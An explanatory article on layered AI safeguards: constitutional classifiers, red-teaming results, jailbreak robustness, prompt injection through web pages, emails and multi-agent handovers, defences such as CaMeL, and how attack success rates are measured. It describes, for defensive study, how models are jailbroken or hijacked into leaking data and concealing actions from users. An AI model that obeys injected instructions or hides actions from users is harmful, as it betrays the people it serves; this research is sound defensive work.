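Developers combine safeguards because each one misses something. In a typical arrangement, a request passes through them in this order:

1. An input classifier reads the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. It cannot know what the model will answer.
2. The model begins to reply, and its safety training may lead it to refuse.
3. An output classifier scores the reply as each token appears and stops it once the score passes a threshold. If it reads only the reply, it may miss an agreed code.
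4. Monitoring software may later pick out an account that repeatedly sets off the classifiers. It acts too late to block the first harmful answer, but it can lead to a closed account or a repaired weakness.

In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, OpenAI lists similar layers for its model GPT-5.6 and says that different users receive different levels of access.

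Sharma and colleagues measured what the first three layers contribute, using a sample of prompts that people had written to attack a guarded system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training lowered this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to slip past the classifiers. The sample is therefore a poor test of how well refusals work against blunt requests, which most people would try first.

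An output classifier has to act before the reply is complete, so Sharma and colleagues train theirs to predict from the opening tokens whether the full reply will be harmful. The training examples come from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on each topic, and software then translates, rewords and disguises them. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new examples. Without the permitted topics, the classifier would learn to block all of chemistry.

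### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic first tested this design by red teaming, which means having people try to break it. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants had mainly exploited the automatic grading, for example with answers that earned points by being very long.

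This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat service, which made it unfit to sell. People usually quote the method's figures from a later version, which guarded against questions about chemical weapons. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks rather than thousands of hours of human effort.

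In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to extract answers to eight questions, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The trial was easier for attackers than real life because an automatic grader immediately showed them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

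Further testing showed that judging questions and answers separately was a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each part of an answer together with the question. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing power to run. They then reduced the computing power needed by adding a less demanding first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

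In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reuses calculations the guarded model has already done. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the score is high, a second classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they miss less than two similar classifiers would.

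Testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got a version to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
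| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None in the paid programme; outside experts found some | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model. Refusals fell less than the announcement suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the new refusal rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% of 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073% for the older design in their own comparison, which makes the drop about a third.

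The gain in robustness is also less certain than the ranking implies. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.7 such vulnerabilities. Even at that rate, testers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none if each query were an independent attempt. The outside experts who broke the two-stage system needed substantial effort and automated tools, but their success shows that a paid programme can miss a universal jailbreak.

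### Base rates and the safety margin

A refusal rate of a fraction of a percent sounds negligible, but harmful requests are rarer still. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others:

harmful requests caught = 100 × 0.99 = 99

innocent requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

The classifier correctly identifies at least 99% of harmful requests and at least 99% of harmless ones, yet only about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. An operator who closed the account behind every blocked request would punish about fifty innocent users for each guilty one. The false alarms would also be concentrated among certain users, such as toxicologists and pharmacists in a hospital.

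The two-stage design allows the first stage to be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags. In real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, or 55,000 in a million, while the full system refused about 500 in a million. Refusing every exchange the probe flagged would have been intolerable.

Operators choose the balance by setting a threshold on the classifier's score. A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that an operator blocks anyway. A disguise makes a harmful request look more innocent, but the classifier still blocks the request if the disguise shifts its score by less than the width of the margin. Anthropic links the kinds of jailbreak to where a request falls relative to this margin. A jailbreak is minor if it gets a request from inside the margin past the threshold.

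As the margin widens, each additional harmful request caught soon means blocking many more innocent ones. Suppose a looser threshold in the example would catch 90 harmful requests and block 500 innocent ones. Moving to the stricter threshold catches nine more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more innocent ones, or 500 for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile if the nine requests concern nerve agents, but may not be if they concern flaws that any scanner can find.

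Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model and widened it again after the Amazon finding, which caused more false alarms during routine programming. To reduce the disruption, it sent blocked requests to an older model so that users still got a response. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later described a narrower margin for biology that blocks far fewer harmless questions.

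A 99% catch rate also gives weaker protection against someone who keeps trying. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. A classifier that judges each exchange separately cannot prevent this, but monitoring can, because the same account would have triggered dozens of alarms before getting through.

### Is full robustness impossible, and is a high cost enough?

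Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. One premise behind this view is that a successful prompt always exists. A mathematical result in NIST's taxonomy supports this premise for any model that retains some chance of the forbidden behaviour. The result does not apply to a model that refuses everything or one that never learned the dangerous material, so the claim concerns models that are both knowledgeable and useful. The result also covers only the model itself, and a classifier might block a prompt that works on the model, though NIST reports a separate limit on what filters can catch.

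Experience shows that jailbreak prompts can be found. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, states that the Institute has developed successful jailbreaks against every model it has tested. It also introduces an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious security request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

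The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's own account, reports that the Institute again found universal jailbreaks for security tasks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before release, some within hours. The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the disguises that lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores. The Institute's testers are experts who work with the developers, so an outsider might need longer. Even so, they have succeeded every time for more than two years, which is strong evidence that skilled people can find such prompts.

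The last premise, that developers cannot fix weaknesses fast enough, is usually false for a single technique. Anthropic's retrained classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases, and OpenAI fixed the specific attacks reported before GPT-5.6's release. But the premise has held so far for jailbreaks as a class, and the Institute expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find similar methods. Full robustness therefore seems out of reach for any capable model now on sale, although nobody has proved that a system that combines classifiers, monitoring and fixes must fail.

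Many developers instead try to make jailbreaks take more effort to find than they are worth. Davies, who works at the Institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He attributes the gain to deliberate engineering, since a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Protection also varies by type of misuse, with testers taking five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

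Whether the extra effort deters attackers depends on who they are. Seven hours, less than a day's work for a specialist, will stop a curious teenager but hardly delay a funded group. Not every attacker has to do the work, because one person can find a universal jailbreak and publish it. Automation may reduce the effort again. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6* system card that it spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of one processor running for 80 years. Attackers can also run such searches, though developers can fix the weaknesses that their own searches find.

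Making a model difficult to jailbreak is enough only if the developer notices an attack and repairs the weakness before many people can use it. *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk on the field's priorities, argues that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard and that quick repair is more practical. Monitoring may detect attackers who must send thousands of suspicious requests, and each repair forces them to start again. Neither monitoring nor repair works for open-weight models once people have downloaded them, and Davies found such models about fifteen times easier to jailbreak.

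## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injections, such as the instruction hidden in a medical scan, can be indirect or direct. In an indirect injection, an outsider writes the instruction into a web page, email or document that someone's assistant later reads, and the assistant follows it against its user's wishes. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, usually to override the rules of the business that runs the assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who tries to make a sales chatbot offer a large discount on a car.

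Some cases fall between the two. A user may copy text from a website into a chat without noticing that it contains an instruction. The user delivers the injection, but a stranger wrote it and it harms the user, so the defender faces the same problem as with an email that hides an instruction.

### How injection differs from a jailbreak

Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, because a user can often get round an operator's rules and a developer's safeguards with the same techniques. Unlike a jailbreaker, who wants the model's answer, the user in an indirect injection usually doesn't know that the assistant is obeying a hidden instruction. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this user is often the one harmed.

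The requested action may also be one that is normally harmless. Suppose a hidden line in a referral letter makes a hospital's AI assistant forward a patient's record to an outside address. Hospital staff forward records every day, and a safety classifier that looks for weapons or malware isn't designed to block such an email. The action is wrong only because nobody entitled to request it did so. A defender therefore has to know where a request came from, which its wording may not reveal.

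Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that an attacker might want an email assistant to leak confidential plans, hide an urgent message, or ask a colleague, in the user's name, to approve something risky. Vassilev and colleagues add that an injected email could make each assistant that reads it send similar emails to all the user's contacts, spreading like a computer worm.

### A web page whose author asks for citations

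Suppose a web page includes a polite line asking AI assistants to cite it. If an assistant uses the page and cites it, no injection has taken place, because the user would have wanted the citation anyway. If the assistant cites the page without having used it, or drops a better source to make room, the line is an injection despite its polite wording, because the assistant has put the page author's wishes ahead of the user's.

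Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found the same text on 540 pages of a single site. The text claims to be the authoritative source on its topic, tells models to trust no other, and demands a citation. An assistant that obeyed would give its user a worse answer.

This definition makes injections hard to count, because a page does not show what its future readers will want. Khodayari and colleagues instead counted any text that functions as an instruction to a machine. Google published a similar survey in April 2026 and sorted what it found by apparent purpose. It classed a site's request that AI summaries include relevant context as benign, but noted that the same technique could easily add misinformation.

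In a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Site operators had written roughly 80% of these injections, often to keep AI systems away from their content. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed injections with unusual wording. They also had 13 models summarise pages containing injections. The models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when given plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was intact. Google's survey found few sophisticated attacks, though its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most injections on the public web are therefore crude. Neither survey covers private email, where an attacker can choose the victim.

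### The argument from the single stream of text

The usual explanation of why injection works has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text.
2. Nothing in that stream proves who wrote which part.
3. So anyone who supplies part of the text can steer a model that acts on it.

The first premise is true of current models, with one qualification. Developers put markers between the system prompt, the user's message and the documents the software fetches, and the software can stop outsiders from forging those markers. But the model processes the markers as tokens like any others, and training makes it likely, but not certain, to respect the boundaries they mark.

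The second premise holds for the text but not for the software around the model. A calendar program records who created each entry, and an email server can check a digital signature. The model receives only the text, including any false claims about who wrote it. A defence that uses information from the software can therefore work better than one that relies on the model's reading of the text.

The conclusion is only about what is possible, not how often it happens. A secretary also receives both the manager's notes and strangers' letters as text but rarely obeys a stranger, and models can learn similar habits. What an injection can achieve also depends on what the model can do. If the model's output goes only to a reader, an injection can deceive that reader but cannot make the model send an email.

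In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Many websites used to build a command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who typed a piece of SQL into a search box could change the command and read or alter the whole database. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database never interprets that text as a command. David C reports that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

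He argues that prompt injection may never have such a complete solution, because a model only predicts the next token and doesn't process instructions separately from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that outsiders can always trick into misusing its powers.

A database can store or compare a customer's name without understanding it, but an assistant has to understand an email to summarise it. Strictly separating instructions from data inside the model would therefore remove much of what makes it useful. But a system could still fix its actions before it opens the email, much as a parameterised query fixes the command before the visitor's text arrives. David C's argument applies only to the model, and he recommends safeguards of this kind outside it.

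### Flaws in products on sale

According to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026), crafted files in a workspace could make Amazon's coding assistant Kiro leak sensitive data. The user only had to open the workspace and send the assistant a message. The same month, Mascellino reported in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (2026) that a single crafted link could make Atlassian's assistant Rovo send out company data. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

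A prompt injection can combine with an ordinary software error. Drupal's advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), dated 2 September, describes such a case in a chatbot module for websites built with the Drupal publishing system. The module did not sufficiently clean some of the chatbot's output before displaying it. Someone who could plant an injection in a site's editorial content could therefore use the chatbot for cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. Such code can often do whatever the visitor can do on that site. Drupal rated the flaw "moderately critical" and noted that the need to plant content first reduced the danger. The standard repair for cross-site scripting is to neutralise any code in a text before the browser displays it, which protects visitors even if the chatbot still obeys the injection.

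### Training models to rank instructions, and filtering what they read

Developers can train a model to weigh instructions by their source. In the instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, the operator's system prompt ranks above the user's messages, and both rank above text from web pages or other tools. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stress that this training offers no guarantee. The training also does little against a false statement that contains no instruction, such as a fake account number on an invoice.

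Training seems to help models resist prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. A model's family and training method predicted its resistance better than its general ability did, so choosing a more capable model is not enough. The participants could see the whole conversation, which few real attackers can. Even so, at a rate of 0.5%, an attacker could expect one success in 200 attempts.

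Other defences change or inspect the model's input and leave the model as it is. Researchers often test them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks and 35 attacker goals. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) collects results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Marking untrusted text to make it stand out let 41.7% of attacks succeed, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text let 27.8% succeed. When there was no attack, the model completed 75.0% of tasks with marking and 85.5% with repetition.

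A detector is a separate model that looks for injections and removes or blocks them. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed about 61% of its tasks under attack with no defence, but only 32% with a detector. The benchmark may account for some failures, because some injections overwrite information that the task requires, such as the details of a bill. But false alarms are also a problem for detectors. When Google searched the web for typical injection phrases, most of its matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection, which a strict detector might stop an assistant from reading.

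Detectors also become less effective when attackers adapt to them. *ROPE* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with attacks adapted to each defence. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 0% to 26.7% against one detector and from 7.6% to 16.0% against another. The rate barely changed against defences that track where data came from or set the plan in advance.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

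Limits on a model's permissions reduce the damage when it obeys an injection. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to the level of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails a company has no right to search its files, so a model reading the email should not be able to search them either. If the software enforces this, no wording in the email can bypass it. But the user also can't have the model do any task that combines the stranger's email with the company's files.

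Asking the user to approve each important action leaves the assistant more useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve things they shouldn't, and that even an attentive person can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Approval is especially difficult by voice, because the user cannot look over a draft.

OpenAI offers a stricter limit in ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts outside connections and limits or disables features such as live browsing and file downloads. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security firm Check Point found a way round it. ChatGPT displayed web page previews in a sandbox, an isolated area with few permissions, but pop-up windows could escape from it. An attacker could have used this to steal a user's chat history. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers.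 Limiting permissions is still useful, but it protects users only as well as the ordinary software that enforces the limits.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A system can keep more of its features if it decides what to do before it reads anything an outsider may have written. In the basic form, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call plan-then-execute, a model turns the user's request into a fixed list of actions, and nothing it reads afterwards can add to the list.

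In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter arrangement with two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, develops this idea. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and a special interpreter runs it while tracking the origin of every piece of data.

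Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Send today's schedule to my manager, Dana." An outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to email the schedule to the outsider as well. Under CaMeL, the request would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a program that fetches today's entries, has the quarantined model format them, looks up Dana in the user's contacts and sends her the result. It has not seen the calendar.
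2. The interpreter fetches the entries. It labels them with their source and with who may read them, and keeps them from the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model formats the entries, and in doing so reads the hidden instruction. Even if it is fooled, it can only return text. The program contains no step that emails an outsider, and the quarantined model cannot add one.
4. The interpreter gives the finished text the labels of everything that went into it.
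5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks it against a security policy. Dana's address came from the user's own contacts, and she may see the schedule, so the email goes out.

The attacker cannot change who receives the email but may still change what it says. The quarantined model could leave out a meeting or insert a false message to Dana. A designer can reduce this risk if the assistant needs only a narrow answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that looks for invoices by having an isolated model answer yes or no for each file. The most an attacker can then do with a malicious file is have it counted as an invoice.

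The policy matters more if the user asks to send the schedule to "whoever organised my first meeting". The address now comes from the calendar, where an outsider may have written it. The interpreter can detect this and block the email or ask the user, but it will also stop some legitimate requests. *ROPE* reports the same problem with its own origin checks on AgentDojo, where ordinary tasks include paying a bill to an account number in a file, the same kind of source an attack would come from.

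In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They extended AgentDojo to this setting and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. They used no security policies, so the results show how well a fixed plan works by itself.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended across agents |
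|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark cannot show any benefit from it for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded. Flash Lite's low attack success rate is not evidence of safety, because the model completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks and may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's tasks.

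On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Extending it across agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. With these two models, an operator therefore loses a noticeable share of completed tasks and stops few or none of the benchmark's attacks. The main benefit would be protection against stronger attacks that the benchmark does not contain. The tradeoff is not worth making for an assistant that recommends restaurants, but it may be for one that can send patient records.

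When each agent had its own CaMeL protection, the few attacks that succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both followed their plans. But the agent in charge pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The extended version of CaMeL stopped all of these attacks by sending instructions and data between agents separately, as in a parameterised database query.

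Even a fixed plan can leave an attacker some influence. If a program alerts the whole team when an email is urgent and files it otherwise, the sender can choose the outcome by claiming urgency. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL permits it because the user's request allowed both outcomes. They also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data on a value, so the software does not yet fully provide the design's guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the programming language used for CaMeL's plans, because some of its features make the flow of information hard to analyse in advance.

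With CaMeL in place, agents fail some tasks they could otherwise complete, mostly because they cannot identify a necessary step until they have seen some data. Better planning can prevent some of these failures, which may be why stronger models tend to have fewer. It cannot help with a request such as "do whatever Dana's email asks", because the user has deliberately made the next steps depend on the email. A system that carries out such a request has to trust Dana and anyone who can write in her name.

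## Measuring robustness: what an attack success rate shows

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack works, or the share of goals that an attacker reaches within a set number of attempts. These can differ enormously. In spring 2025 nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in a competition organised by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports several results, and each could pass for the success rate:

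| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 1.8 million | about 3.4% |
| Successes on a single query, using a curated set of attacks | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Successes within ten queries, using the curated set | nearly 100% |
| Models that failed at least once | 100% |

Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports both a 100% attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would think the danger much greater than a reader who saw only the second. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rely on comparing unlike things or on poor measurements.

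### Goals, judges and useful answers

A measured success rate can depend on which requests the testers choose. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half ask for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and half are plainly harmful. The researchers first put each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests (8%) at least once, but none of the plainly harmful ones.

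An attack's success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Measuring a success rate also requires a way to decide whether each attack worked. For prompt injection, software can often check whether the agent took the harmful action, as it did in 39 of the 41 scenarios in the public competition to hijack 13 models. In most of them, a language model also scored the visible reply for whether the agent had concealed the action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* states that the organisers set the pass mark from experience and did not tune it on the new data. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting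 it for judging, so the 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Jailbreaks are harder to judge because the result is a piece of writing. Timm and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini score each answer for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content it contained. They then compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The automatic judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those error rates held everywhere, the measured rate would be:

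measured rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

Because of the judge's errors, a model that resisted every attack would appear to fail 2.3% of the time, and one that resisted none would appear to fail only 76% of the time. A very low reported rate may therefore be due entirely to these errors. People also make mistakes. When reviewers rechecked the 84 answers on which the human and automatic verdicts differed, without seeing either verdict, they reversed the human label in 18 cases.

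An answer can pass all these checks and still be useless. The human labellers were not specialists in weapons or hacking, so they checked only whether an answer was detailed enough for a specialist to assess. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy or how much an answer would help an attacker. They cite research suggesting that the most capable models lose little ability when jailbroken, so inaccuracy may be a smaller problem than it was with older models. But even an accurate answer may give an attacker only information that anyone can find in a library.

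### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. But attempts are seldom independent, mainly because some targets are much weaker than others.

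An average attack success rate does not show how successes are spread across scenarios. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios and the average success rate is 2%. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will break about 87 of them. But the average would also be 2% if attempts succeeded half the time in four scenarios and never in the other 96. The attacker would then break those four within the first few attempts at each and gain nothing from further attempts.

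Measured results for Anthropic's models fall between the two extremes. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
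|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The prediction is fairly close for ten or fifteen attempts and badly wrong for a hundred or more. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach the 78.6% success rate that took 200 attempts against Opus 4.6. The prediction can also be too low, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. To show how well a model withstands repeated attacks, a developer should therefore publish measured rates for several numbers of attempts. General figures are of little use here because models differ so much. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding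 new ways to fool AI* (2025) reports a success rate of about 50% within ten attempts, well above the rate for Opus 4.5 and far below the rate for many of its contemporaries.

### Adaptive evaluation

A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, testers first study the defence, then design attacks to defeat it, as a capable attacker would. The difference became clear in research on altered images.

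Standard attacks on image classifiers use the gradient to choose how to change each pixel. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose a change. The classifier is no stronger, and a change that crosses a rounding boundary can still fool it. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradient. They adjusted their attacks, for example by replacing a step that obscured the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing it. The adjusted attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

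*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* cites a similar finding for language models. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

Adaptive tests are more realistic but harder to compare, because their results depend on the testers. In the Gray Swan competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. VentureBeat warns against comparing one developer's score against known attacks with another's success rate against an attacker who adapted in real time. Such a comparison could make the developer that ran the harder test look worse.

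### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, chose a static test so that every developer's models would face the same attacks. Its researchers Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers sampled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

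They tested each combination on eight goals in each of the five fields. If it succeeded on at least half the goals in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on half, they ran it on all 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. The results for the four flagship models date from June and July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
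|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The gap between the models is far too large to be explained by judging errors or chance. Expertise also made a great difference. A random combination had a 6% chance of being universal against Grok 4.5, while one chosen by the expert had a 77% chance. The expert mostly exploited the same weak fields as the random search, but far more efficiently. A newer model does not always have better safeguards. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in every other field a similar number or more worked against the newer model.

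The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. The judge misses 23.6% of successes, so a technique that always worked would score about 76% on average, barely above the bar. In biology the judge missed a third, so such a technique would average only 67%, below the bar. The absence of universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although both systems blocked most of the plain biological requests before the model could answer. The judge's misses are less likely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol, because people who checked 200 answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no successful jailbreaks.

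The costs in the table are what the researchers spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works:

cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose a query costs 2 cents and one combination in ten passes the first test. The attacker uses 8 queries on every combination and 95 more on each one that passes, for an average of 17.5 queries per combination. Suppose also that one combination in 50 is universal, and that many of those are variations on the same idea, so the correction is 2. The search then costs $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35.

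This method puts the cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro at $307 to $581, depending on the field, so the claim that it broke for under $300 holds only for the simpler average. The two methods also differ on where Grok 4.5 is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives cyber as its cheapest field, at $24, while the second method makes cyber the most expensive of the four fields in which it broke, at $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the dollar figures. All the dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

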